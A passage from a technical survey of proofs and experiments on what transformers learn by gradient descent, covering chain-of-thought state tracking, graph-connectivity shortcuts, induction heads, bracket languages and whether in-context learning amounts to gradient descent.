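The mistake is in the step that Chen and colleagues adapt from the parity proof, where they treat the labels for two different hidden sets as independent. This works for parity, but two random halves of the bits share about half their members, so their majorities agree about two thirds of the time.

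Gradient descent can find the hidden bits easily because each is correlated with the label. With 33 hidden bits out of 64, the average of xⱼy is 0.14 for a hidden bit and zero for any other. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, one gradient step on unlimited data gives every hidden bit the same positive weight and leaves the other weights at zero, so the sign of the output is the majority of the hidden bits. With 100,000 samples, the noise in each average is only about 0.003.

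Even a corrected theorem of this type would apply only to training on final labels, using gradients that are averaged over one fixed sample and have small errors. It would not cover training with supervised intermediate steps, exact gradients, or gradients from small random batches, which can differ from the full gradient by more than the theorem allows.

### Tracking a state through a long sequence

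Parity and majority have short solutions without a chain of thought, but other tasks may require one. In state tracking, the network starts from a known state, applies a series of actions and outputs the result. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a format called LEGO, in which each clause defines one variable in terms of another. For example, if the prompt is c = −b, b = +a, a = −1, the chain of thought is b = −1, c = +1.

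The model is a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, a feedforward layer and no position encoding. To write the next step, the head must attend to two clauses: the newest answer and the clause that applies the next action to it. The feedforward layer then computes the new value. In trained networks, attention concentrated on these two clauses.

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the task from problems of constant length. How much longer the test problems can be depends on the actions:

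- If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, the trained network solves problems up to length d^(c*), where d is the longest length the set-up allows and c* is a constant between 0 and 1. Rotating a six-sided dial is an example, because only one of the six rotations takes position 1 to position 3.
- If the actions are all permutations of n items, the trained network only handles problems longer by a constant factor. Of the 120 permutations of five items, 24 send item 1 to position 3.

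In the second case, the right clauses lose more attention to distracting ones. As in the tree task, their lead in the logits has to grow with the logarithm of the length, so a lead proportional to log d is enough for lengths up to some power of d. With a lead of 5, the two right clauses get 97% of the attention at the end of a problem with five actions, but only 60% with 100 actions.

For permutations, Huang and colleagues extend the problem length by self-training. The network generates its own chains for problems of length 2^k, trains on them, and can then solve problems of length 2^(k+1). Going from length 4 to length 1,024 takes eight rounds, and reaching the maximum length d takes a number of rounds proportional to log d. The longer problems don't need supplied solutions, but each round relies on the previous round's network solving problems of its new length correctly.

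In experiments, networks trained on short rotation problems remained almost perfect on much longer ones, but networks trained on permutations of five items lost accuracy soon after problems exceeded the training length. After several rounds of self-training, the permutation network did as well as the rotation network.

### Does state tracking need a chain of thought?

The answer depends on a conjecture about two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that take any number of inputs. NC¹ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with gates that take a fixed number of inputs, where the depth grows like the logarithm of the input length.

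Transformers with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class contained in NC¹. Tracking permutations of five or more items is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if the two classes differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must write out intermediate steps to do it. Huang and colleagues' theorem would then be the first proof that gradient descent teaches a transformer a task outside TC⁰. Parity is in TC⁰, so for that task intermediate steps only make existing solutions easier to find.

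The separation still appears to be a conjecture in late 2026, although AI systems have settled several old problems in complexity theory since October. Fortnow singles out three of the results that OpenAI released that month in *Open No More* (2026), and this separation is not among them. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, the proof doesn't supply a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

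### Moving the steps into the layers

Writing out intermediate steps slows a network down every time it is used. Bai and colleagues avoided this in their multiplication network by gradually removing the steps during training until the network answered directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that a similar method works for parity.

The network has log₂ k layers, one for each level of Kim and Suzuki's tree. In the example with hidden bits 1, 2, 4 and 5, it has two layers and training has two stages. In the first stage, the input contains the correct x₇ and x₈, and the first layer learns which pairs of values to multiply. The second stage replaces x₇ and x₈ with zeros, so the first layer has to compute them, and the second layer learns to multiply them to get x₉. At test time all the steps are blank, and the network computes the answer in one pass. With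 32 hidden bits, training takes five stages, while the usual method of deleting one step at a time would take 31.

All attention weights start at zero. Each stage draws a fresh batch of examples, takes one gradient step and rounds the weights to integers. Under these conditions, a number of samples polynomial in the input length is enough.

An untrained layer, like an untrained step in Kim and Suzuki's network, outputs nearly −1 at almost every position. In a stack of layers, the next layer then receives nearly identical values everywhere and can't learn which positions matter. The paper solves this with gates that control how much each layer replaces the old value at each position with a new one. The rounding, a separate learning rate for each stage and a mask that restricts each step to lower levels keep errors from spreading. The gates, the mask and φ are set by hand, and the mask and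 gates contain the level structure of the tree, so training only has to find the right positions within it.

### Selecting neighbours one at a time

Parity has a natural series of steps, but labelling a point by majority vote among its K nearest neighbours doesn't obviously have one. Wu and Cao construct a chain that selects one neighbour per step and then masks it.

Each example's token holds its input, its label (+1 or −1) and its own position code. The query's token holds the query input, a label total of 0 and its own code. At each step, the head attends to the nearest unused example and adds that example's label and code to the query token. The network appends the result as a new token and starts the next step from it. A negative block in the query-key matrix lowers the logit of every token whose code the current token already holds, so the head doesn't select the same example twice.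 This block also keeps the query from attending to itself, which it would otherwise do because all inputs have length one, so none is closer to the query than the query itself.

Suppose K is 3 and the four closest examples have dot products of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 with the query and labels of +1, −1, +1 and −1. If the matching scale is 20 and the masking scale is 40, the label totals after steps one, two and three are 0.96, −0.03 and 0.97. The ideal totals are 1, 0 and 1. The final total is positive, which gives the right answer, +1.

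Wu and Cao prove that gradient descent on the population loss recovers this construction. For the proof, they draw new position codes in each round of training, with random order and random signs. This symmetry reduces the weight matrices to a few coefficients, as random labels did in the tree task. The coefficients grow without bound but their ratios converge, so the network learns to select and mask at the same time. The trained network also works on a broader class of inputs than assumed in the training analysis.

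## When more than one solution fits the training data

Most of the proofs so far compare the trained weights with one construction. But many other settings of the weights usually solve the task, and training may end at one of those instead. Some proofs remove this freedom in advance by freezing a weight, as *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* does.

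When more than one solution fits the training data, the one that gradient flow reaches can depend on the starting weights. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to output 5 for the input (1, 2). Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits. Starting from weights (0, 0), gradient flow can only move in the direction (1, 2), so it stops at the weights (1, 2). Starting from (5, 0), which already fits, it doesn't move. For the new input (1, 0), the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs 5.

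*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves in general that when a least-squares problem has many exact solutions, gradient flow from the origin reaches the one with the smallest norm. This preference is called an implicit bias, and it also depends on how the model is parameterized. If each weight is the square of a trained number, and both trained numbers start tiny and equal, gradient flow brings the weights near (0, 2.5).

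In a transformer, the competing solutions can be different algorithms that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

### Connectivity by matrix powers

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) study networks that decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in an undirected graph. The input is the adjacency matrix G, which has 1s on the diagonal and wherever two nodes share an edge. Entry (i, j) of Gᵏ counts the walks of length k from i to j. Because the 1s on the diagonal let a walk stay at a node for a step, this entry is positive exactly when i and j are at most k edges apart.

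The network is a disentangled transformer that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of softmax. Its hidden state starts as h = [I, G], where I is the identity matrix. Each layer computes

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h,

where n is the number of nodes and W the layer's query-key matrix, and appends the result to h. The output is the sum of all n × n blocks of h, and a positive entry means "connected".

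The construction sets every W to the identity. With one layer, the output is

I + G + (1/n)(I + G + G² + G³).

In a chain of five nodes, the pair of first and fourth nodes gets a score of 1/n, and the pair of first and fifth nodes gets 0. Each layer multiplies three copies of the hidden state, so it triples the highest power of G. Two layers reach G⁹, and L layers solve every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ.

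No non-negative weights do better. Ye and colleagues prove that for any such weights there is a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which the network fails, if n is at least (7/3)·3ᴸ + 2. Their proof distinguishes two cases:

- Some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes in some graph. Later layers can't cancel this score, because no weight is negative. At most 4·3ᴸ⁻¹ nodes are needed to produce it, so a new graph can contain those nodes and, separately, a path of length 3ᴸ + 1. The network gets this graph wrong.
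- No layer ever makes such a mistake. Then information spreads by at most a factor of three per layer, and the network misses the two ends of a path of length 3ᴸ + 1.

### A shortcut based on degrees

Relabelling the nodes of a graph should only relabel the answer. Ye and colleagues prove that a layer with non-negative weights respects this symmetry exactly when its weight matrix has the form

W = A⊗I + B⊗J,

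where J is the matrix of all ones. The notation means that W consists of n × n blocks, each equal to a·I + b·J, and that A and B list the values of a and b. For one layer and eight nodes, the 256 weights reduce to eight numbers. As in the tree proof, gradient descent on the population loss preserves the form once the weights have it.

The A part combines only nodes that are linked by edges, so it computes powers of G. Many choices of A work. With one layer, a positive entry in the block that compares G with G is enough, because it adds multiples of G² and G³ to the output. The construction uses one of these choices, and they all carry out the same algorithm.

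The B part ignores the edges between the two nodes it compares. Multiplying G by a vector of ones gives the degrees (here, the number of neighbours plus one), so this part computes products of degrees and similar totals. It tends to classify two nodes as connected if both have many neighbours. This is often correct on random graphs, since most well-connected nodes belong to one large component. It fails on two separate cliques (groups in which every node is linked to every other).

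### How the training graphs decide

Ye and colleagues turn a score z into the probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz) that the pair is connected, where α is a positive constant. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is then α for an unconnected pair and −α(1 − φ)/φ for a connected one. The gradient therefore pushes the score of every unconnected pair down equally strongly. It pushes the score of a connected pair up nine times as strongly as that when φ = 0.1, but only a ninth as strongly when φ = 0.9.

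Early in training, most connected pairs have low probabilities, so A and B both grow. Once the easy pairs have probabilities near 1, they contribute almost no gradient. Unconnected pairs then push B down, while connected pairs that are too far apart for the A part push B up, because only the shortcut can raise their scores.

A small case shows the balance for a one-layer network, whose limit is a distance of 3. Suppose some training graphs consist of two chains of four nodes, which are within the limit, and the rest are single chains of eight nodes, which are beyond it. Let the A part already predict every pair within distance 3 with near certainty. Give the shortcut one weight b, so that the pair (i, j) gets the extra score (b/8)·dᵢ·sⱼ, where dᵢ is the degree of i and sⱼ adds up the degrees of j and its neighbours, counting j twice. The value of b with the lowest loss then gives these probabilities:

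| Share of eight-node chains | Middle nodes of two separate chains (not connected) | Ends of an eight-node chain (connected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 93% | 68% |

The shortcut always gives two ends from different four-node chains the same probability as the two ends of the eight-node chain, although only the ends of the eight-node chain are connected. This happens because the two pairs have the same degrees.

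Ye and colleagues prove which way these forces push B for two kinds of graph, starting from B = 0. A connected graph beyond the limit always pushes B up. A disconnected graph within the limit pushes B down if the penalty on unconnected pairs outweighs the reward on connected ones. The proof does not cover disconnected graphs beyond the limit, which matter most in the experiments. The experiments use random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, so on average about four nodes have no edges, and almost every graph is disconnected.

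The formula for the slope still covers such graphs. In a graph made of a five-node chain and a three-node chain, a one-layer network misses one connected pair, the ends of the longer chain. That pair pushes b up harder than all the unconnected pairs push it down, until the pair's probability reaches about 4%. So a disconnected graph beyond the limit also favours the shortcut, but only weakly.

### Random graphs, chains and cliques

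Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion of these random graphs, counting a graph as correct only if the network got every pair right. Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs but close to zero on graphs made of two ten-node chains or two ten-node cliques. Neither an extensive hyperparameter search nor extra layers fixed this. The network's capacity isn't the obstacle, since the longest distance in a ten-node chain is 9, the most that two layers can handle.

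The limit appeared clearly in trained networks. Disentangled transformers with two layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and those with three layers were equally accurate up to 27 edges. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges. The bound held even though these networks could use negative weights, which its proof does not cover.

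Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer disentangled transformer on 4,096 random graphs with eight nodes, using plain gradient descent from random weights. The weight matrix approached the form A⊗I + B⊗J, although nothing constrained it to do so. The share of the B part rose for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps and then fell, but not to zero. When the training set contained only graphs of diameter 3 or less, the A part eventually accounted for nearly all of the weight matrix's squared norm.

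The same fix worked on the standard two-layer transformer. Trained only on graphs of diameter 9 or less, it generalised to the two-chain graphs and did better on the cliques. For one-layer networks, a cut-off of 3 gave the best balance. Those trained on graphs of diameter 2 or less solved short chains but failed on longer ones, and those also trained on graphs of diameter 4 struggled with both.

A few graphs beyond the limit did little damage. The network still got the chain graphs right as long as the A part kept more than roughly 90% of the squared norm.

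### How much of this is proved

Ye and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for projected gradient descent, which resets every negative weight to zero after each step. The loss is the population loss plus a small penalty on the squared weights, and the weights start in the form A⊗I + B⊗J. Under these conditions, every limit point of training is a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker). At such a point, each weight either has zero gradient or is zero and would become negative after a gradient step without the reset. The theorem doesn't rule out training that keeps moving between several KKT points without settling on one, and a KKT point need not be a global minimum.

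Ye and colleagues also prove that B = 0 at any KKT point where the penalty on unconnected pairs outweighs the reward on connected ones. This condition depends on the trained network's predictions, and they don't derive it from the training distribution. They therefore have no theorem that the shortcut disappears when the share of graphs beyond the limit is below a given threshold.

In the example with eight-node chains, b reaches zero only if there are no such chains, because assigning probability zero to a connected pair gives an infinite loss. The proofs avoid the infinite loss by giving φ a positive minimum value. If one graph in a hundred is an eight-node chain, b = 0 satisfies the condition only if that minimum is above about 0.007.

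Ye and colleagues also conclude that a network with B = 0 reaches its full capacity of 3ᴸ. The lemma they cite proves that such a network never connects nodes further apart than 3ᴸ, but not that it finds every connected pair within that distance.

### When both solutions fit perfectly

In the connectivity task, the shortcut grows because the algorithm can't fit all the data. A network can also learn a shortcut when the algorithm fits every training example. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove this for a copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. A trigger token occurs twice, and the network has to output the token that followed it the first time. In each training sequence, the number ℓ of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer is always in the middle of the sequence.

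A network can search for the earlier trigger, as an induction head does, or just attend to the middle position. Both methods are always right on the training data, but only the search still works when the two gaps differ.

The network has one layer, and each token's embedding already includes the previous token. Training takes one large gradient step on the value matrix and then one on the query-key matrix, both starting from zero. The second step writes both the positional solution and the search solution into the query-key matrix. The positional solution needs a separate entry for each length ℓ, with a strength of about q/ℓ, where q is the probability of that length. The search solution uses the same entry for every length, so its strength is the sum of all these terms. If there are several possible triggers, each has its own search entry, and the strength is divided by the number of triggers.

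The outcome therefore depends on the largest q/ℓ divided by the sum of all q/ℓ. If ℓ is always 3, this ratio is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, it is 0.27. Kawata and colleagues prove that, with N triggers, the network learns to search if the ratio is below a threshold of order 1/N, and fails on some unequal gaps if the ratio is above another threshold of the same order.

Longer sequences lower the ratio but take more compute to process. The distribution that brings the ratio down to 1/N with the least compute makes the probability of each length ℓ proportional to ℓ, up to ℓ = N. For four triggers, lengths 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. More varied lengths also favoured the search in a three-layer transformer trained with AdamW, though the transition was less sharp than in the theory.

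Even among weights that implement the search, training favors some over others. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a small attention model trained with the squared loss on a similar task. Solutions with finite weights may exist, but under the paper's technical assumptions, gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound in the direction that separates matches from non-matches by the widest margin.

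### When the starting weights decide

The same data can also lead to different solutions from different starting weights. *Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this for sequences of 0s and 1s in which each token depends only on the one before. A 0 switches to 1 with probability p, and a 1 switches to 0 with probability q. Tokens tend to alternate if p + q is above 1 and to repeat if it is below 1.

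In experiments, the weight matrices of a one-layer transformer became nearly rank one, so Makkuva and colleagues reduce the network to an embedding scale e and a feedforward weight w. They leave out attention at first, because the current token is all the network needs. Changing the current token from 0 to 1 then changes the output logit by

e²(1 + 2w|w|),

and the loss is lowest when this equals log((1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)).

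For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the target is −1.39. The network uses the same embedding to read and predict tokens, so the factor e² is a square and never negative. When w is near zero, the network can therefore only make repetition more likely. It can predict alternation only when w is below −0.71, which makes the bracket negative.

With a small initialization, any nonzero e makes the predictions worse, so gradient flow shrinks e to zero. The network then predicts the overall token frequencies regardless of the current token, with a loss of 0.666 instead of the best possible 0.619. The same initialization leads to a global minimum when p + q is below 1.

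The proof relies on gradient flow conserving e² − w² − sign(w)·log|w|. Each path therefore stays on a curve and ends at a point on that curve where the gradient is zero. For example, starting at e = 0.5, w = −1 leads to e = 0.79, w = −1.27 for the data above, and to e = 1.50, w = −0.05 for p = 0.2 and q = 0.3. Both endpoints are global minima for their data. Makkuva and colleagues identify a region of starting points that lead to a global minimum for any p and q with p + q ≠ 1.

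They tested this on the full one-layer transformer, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Training from small random weights reached the loss of the frequency-only solution, while training from weights inside the region reached the optimal loss. When they include attention as a third variable, they prove that gradient flow converges to some point with zero gradient, but they don't determine which starting values lead to which points.

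The bad minimum for p + q above 1 occurs when the embedding and output weights are tied. Chen and colleagues train them separately, and the frequency-only solution is then only a saddle point. But their sequences favour repetition, which for two tokens means p + q is below 1, so their theorem doesn't cover the alternating sequences that lead to the bad minimum.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs two-layer transformers that handle sequences in which each token depends on any fixed number of earlier tokens. Its training proof covers only dependence on one previous token, in a simplified network. The paper compares these simplifications to a good choice of starting weights.

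### Many attention patterns for one bracket language

A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" belongs to it and "([)]" doesn't. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to know the last bracket that is still open. The obvious construction attends only to that bracket, like a program reading the top of a stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that very different attention patterns are also optimal.

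Wen and colleagues study two-layer transformers whose first layer gives only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. To predict optimally at every length, the second layer must make the contributions of a matching pair cancel. Otherwise, inserting the same pair thousands of times makes its leftover contribution dominate, and after normalisation the network can no longer tell which earlier bracket is open. Cancellation requires the attention logits of an opening bracket and its partner to differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the current token. Wen and colleagues prove that this balance condition is also sufficient, given a suitable choice of the remaining weights.

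Uniform attention meets the condition. In the prefix "[()", if "(" contributes a vector v and ")" contributes −v, the two cancel and the remaining vector identifies "[" as the open bracket. A feedforward layer can then compute the prediction from that vector, although the attention pattern contains no information about the nesting. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

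Standard training didn't tend to produce the stack-like pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on sequences with two bracket types, a nesting depth of at most 4 and fewer than 28 brackets. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed. Over 40 random starts, the average squared distance between two networks' attention patterns on a test prefix was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The distance fell to 0.24 when the first layer was fixed to output only each bracket's type and depth, so part of the variation came from the first layer.

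These networks were much less accurate on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. Adding a loss term that penalised violations of the balance condition improved that accuracy, so even here the solutions that fit the training lengths differed in how well they handled longer sequences.

Inspecting a single weight matrix isn't enough to determine what a network computes. Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough random transformer can approximate any given smaller transformer once some of its weights are set to zero. For any one matrix, two networks pruned this way can have the same weights in that matrix but compute different functions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that whole circuits can also be ambiguous, since several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of the same trained network and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

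An attention pattern that resembles a construction is weak evidence that a network uses the constructed algorithm. Ye and colleagues' decomposition is stronger evidence because it accounts for the entire weight matrix and its two parts make opposite predictions on graphs such as the two cliques.

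## Comparing the theorems with trained models

Most of the theorems describe simplified networks, so theorists usually train a network as well and compare it with the construction. They have four main ways to do this, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Train the simplified network from the theorem and plot its tracked quantities. This tests the approximations in the proof, but it can't show what other networks learn.
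- Train a standard transformer on the same task and compare its accuracy and attention maps with the construction's.
- Translate a standard transformer's weights into the coordinates of the construction, which allows a comparison of every entry.
- Intervene on a trained network by replacing or removing part of its computation, and check whether the output changes as the construction predicts.

Weights are better evidence than attention maps because a map covers only the inputs that someone tried.

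### Tracked quantities in a simplified network

Yang and colleagues watched their tracked entries change as the proof describes. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also tested whether the quantities their proof leaves out matter. Their prompt lists labeled items and then repeats one, and the network must output that item's label.

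The network is a disentangled transformer with two attention layers and an output matrix, all trained together starting from zero. If item and position vectors each have D entries, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training on the population loss, for data whose distribution is unchanged by rotation.

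Training the network with stochastic gradient descent produced weights of the predicted form, and only three of the 19 numbers grew large. These three, one in each attention layer and one in the output matrix, together form an induction head.

Muşat and colleagues then trained only these three numbers and kept the other 16 at zero. The induction head formed slightly sooner than before. This supports their next theorem, in which they assume that only the three numbers train and prove that these always emerge in the same order and that the time until the induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Their experiments agreed with the theorem, although they used the same simplified network.

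### Attention maps and accuracy: selective induction heads

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) compares a hand-built three-layer network with trained ones. In its task, each token depends only on the token k places earlier. The lag k comes from a fixed set and varies between sequences, while the table of transition probabilities stays the same. The network can store the table in its weights, but it has to infer the lag from the sequence.

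Suppose the tokens are A and B, the table repeats the earlier token with probability 0.9, and the lag is 1 or 2. For the sequence A B A B A B, the construction works as follows:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the positions one and two places back, with the logarithm of the transition probability as the logit. From the third position on, the token one place back differs and the token two places back is the same. The softmax therefore gives lag 1 a share of 0.1 and lag 2 a share of 0.9.
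2. The second layer averages these shares over the sequence. It needs one head per lag, because the shares are stored by position and a head that read every position would mix up the lags. With K lags, each head reads every K-th position.
3. The third layer turns the averages into logits and copies the token that determines the next one under the winning lag. Here that is the fifth token, A, so the network predicts A with probability 0.9.

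The ideal method for long sequences is maximum likelihood, which multiplies the transition probabilities for each lag and picks the lag with the largest product. The construction averages shares instead, so it finds the same lag only if the true lag has the highest share on average. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that this condition holds for two lags and for lags whose tokens are independent, and rely on numerical checks for other cases. They don't prove that gradient descent reaches the construction.

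They trained networks with Adam on sequences of 128 tokens from a five-token alphabet. Three-layer networks, both standard and disentangled, predicted as well as the construction, which matched maximum likelihood. Two-layer networks failed with every number of heads they tried. For lags 3, 5 and 7, the attention maps of the first and third layers were nearly identical to the construction's. The second layer's maps had similar diagonal stripes but differed in detail, probably because many ways of averaging the shares are equally good.

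Trained networks did not always match the construction when the second layer had only one head. In that case the construction uses only every K-th position, or about 25 of the 123 useful positions when there are five lags. Some trained one-head networks predicted better than this, so they must have used more of the sequence, but D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how. Standard networks also matched the best possible accuracy with embeddings of 64 numbers, although the construction uses a separate slot for each of the 128 positions. The construction proves that three layers are enough, but trained networks can use the second layer more efficiently.

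### Reading the weights directly

The raw weight matrices of a standard transformer are hard to read because training chooses the embedding vectors. Muşat and colleagues avoided this problem in a two-layer network with learned embeddings, separate query, key and value matrices, and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the embeddings of two positions, and K and Q are the first layer's key and query matrices, then

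(Kpᵢ)ᵀ(Qpⱼ)

is the part of the attention logit that depends on those positions. Computing such products for all tokens and positions gives tables that determine the network's output on every possible input.

Apart from some noise, the tables showed an induction head. This method works because the network has no feedforward layers.

For networks trained on ordinary text, no one has a construction to compare with. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, instead derive a formula for the weights early in training. They expand the gradient around weights that are zero or very small and keep only the largest term. After s steps with learning rate η, a network without feedforward layers then has approximately these weights:

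- The output matrix is sη times B, a table of how often each token follows each other token.
- Each value matrix is (s(s − 1)/2)η² times a product of B and a table of which tokens tend to occur earlier in the same text.
- Each query-key matrix is about (s⁴/8)η⁴ times a matrix Q built from the same statistics, if s is large.

With η = 0.005, the exact factors after five steps are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002, so the output matrix moves first and attention last, as in Han and Ghoshdastidar's task.

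Im and colleagues tested the formula on a three-layer network trained on simple children's stories. At the sequence length of 200 and the learning rate they used, the theorem covers only five steps. Even then, the error it allows in a query-key matrix is more than 1,000 times the factor in front of Q. The trained weights matched the formula far better than the theorem guarantees, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 throughout 100 passes through the data. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so this doesn't test the predicted size of the weights.

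With a learning rate ten times larger, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210, so the network was still far from a good language model.

Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 24 layers, feedforward layers and many heads, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They could not read the statistics directly from its weights, so they compared the model's patterns of similarity between tokens with the formula's over the first 512 steps. The two agreed strongly in nearly every layer early on, but the model then drifted away from the formula, starting with its lower layers. The formula therefore describes such a model's early training but not its final weights.

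### Intervening on a network that searches trees

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their six-layer network on 150,000 trees with 16 nodes each. The network correctly output the whole path from root to goal for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. They suspected that it climbs the tree from the goal, with each layer after the first fetching the next node up. In the example tree with goal 8, the second layer would fetch node 4, the third node 2 and the fourth node 1.

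To test this, they took pairs of trees that share the node a given layer should fetch but differ elsewhere. They ran the network on one tree and replaced that layer's attention output with its output on the other tree. If the layer fetches only that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, where 0% means guessing uniformly.

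Each of these look-ups is the same operation as in Yang and colleagues' backward construction, so the experiment is evidence that ordinary training finds it too. The experiment can't confirm their theorem, which doesn't cover stacked layers or a network that must answer without writing steps.

The two networks also differ on long paths. The one-layer network can take as many steps as the path needs, but six layers allow only five look-ups. For longer paths, Brinkmann and colleagues found two mechanisms that have no counterpart in the construction:

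- The network climbs from several other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths at positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, such as commas. The last layers join these pieces. Replacing the stored contents did almost nothing for paths of up to five edges, but it strongly affected longer ones.
- The last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that are not leaves. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, since the path can't pass through a leaf.

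The second mechanism is a shortcut that lowers the training loss without finding the path. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on edges in random order but analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. They saw signs that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with small differences.

### Do pretrained models learn in context by gradient descent?

The regression constructions led Dai and colleagues to the much broader claim that a pretrained language model in effect fine-tunes itself by gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the theory establishes only that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on a given task, not that training on ordinary text finds such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, trained their networks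 directly on regression prompts rather than ordinary text.

Shen and colleagues' other arguments vary in strength. One is that if von Oswald and colleagues' construction were scaled to the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in its query and key matrices would be zero, while LLaMA-7B's real matrices are much denser. This is weak evidence, because rotating the embedding space makes a sparse construction dense without changing what it computes.

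Shen and colleagues' argument from the order of the examples is better. A gradient step on a batch of examples doesn't depend on their order, but a language model's answers do. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more across the orders than those of copies fine-tuned on the examples, even with optimizers that process examples one after another. This rules out exact equality with a batch gradient step, but a model that only approximates gradient descent could still be sensitive to order.

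Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples. On four text classification tasks, the two methods produced different lists of most likely next tokens. The lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders were more similar to each other. Fine-tuning was also less accurate than prompting in most cases. On a news classification task, it reached 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. Updating only the value matrix of a single layer did not close the gap. Shen and colleagues could not test every subset of the weights, so the model might still perform gradient descent on some small internal model.

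Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found problems in Dai and colleagues' evidence. Dai and colleagues had measured how similarly prompting and fine-tuning change the outputs of the attention layers. Their measure rescales the outputs before subtracting the original ones, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, an untrained network, which can't learn from its prompt, scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five tasks. The evidence against Dai and colleagues is less clear for changes in attention scores, where the trained network did better on three of the five tasks.

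Deutch and colleagues also point out that gradient descent updates each layer using information from later layers, while a model reading a prompt can only pass information forward. They therefore tested a version in which each layer learns from its own prediction. This raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low, since 1 is a perfect match.

A more recent result seems to revive the claim. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a prompt on a transformer layer always equals a change to the feedforward weights. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the prompt, and a + δ the output with it. If W is the first feedforward matrix, the smallest change that has the same effect as the prompt is

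ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖².

For example, if W is the identity, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), then ΔW has a 1 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The changed matrix maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is what the original matrix outputs with the prompt.

Dherin and colleagues show that the successive implicit weight changes from lengthening a prompt can be written as steps of gradient descent. But they point out that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written this way with a suitable loss. The formula also holds for untrained networks and for architectures without attention, so it can't be used to identify the algorithm that training has produced. In their experiments, the implicit changes resembled those from fine-tuning, but the transformers were trained on linear regression, not language. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the formula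 to the architectures of the Llama and Gemma language models. The change depends on the current token, so it has to be recomputed for each token, whereas fine-tuning makes a single lasting change.

Other recent work suggests different mechanisms. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers given the same examples on six text classification datasets. The models' answers agreed slightly more often with a majority vote among the examples' labels (the nearest-neighbour method) than with logistic regression, which gradient descent can train. On one news dataset with ten examples, all the methods were 88% or 89% accurate. On movie reviews, the language models reached 90% to 93% and the classifiers only 72% or 73%, probably because the models already knew how to recognise a positive review. Agreement on answers is only indirect evidence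 about the mechanism, and the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

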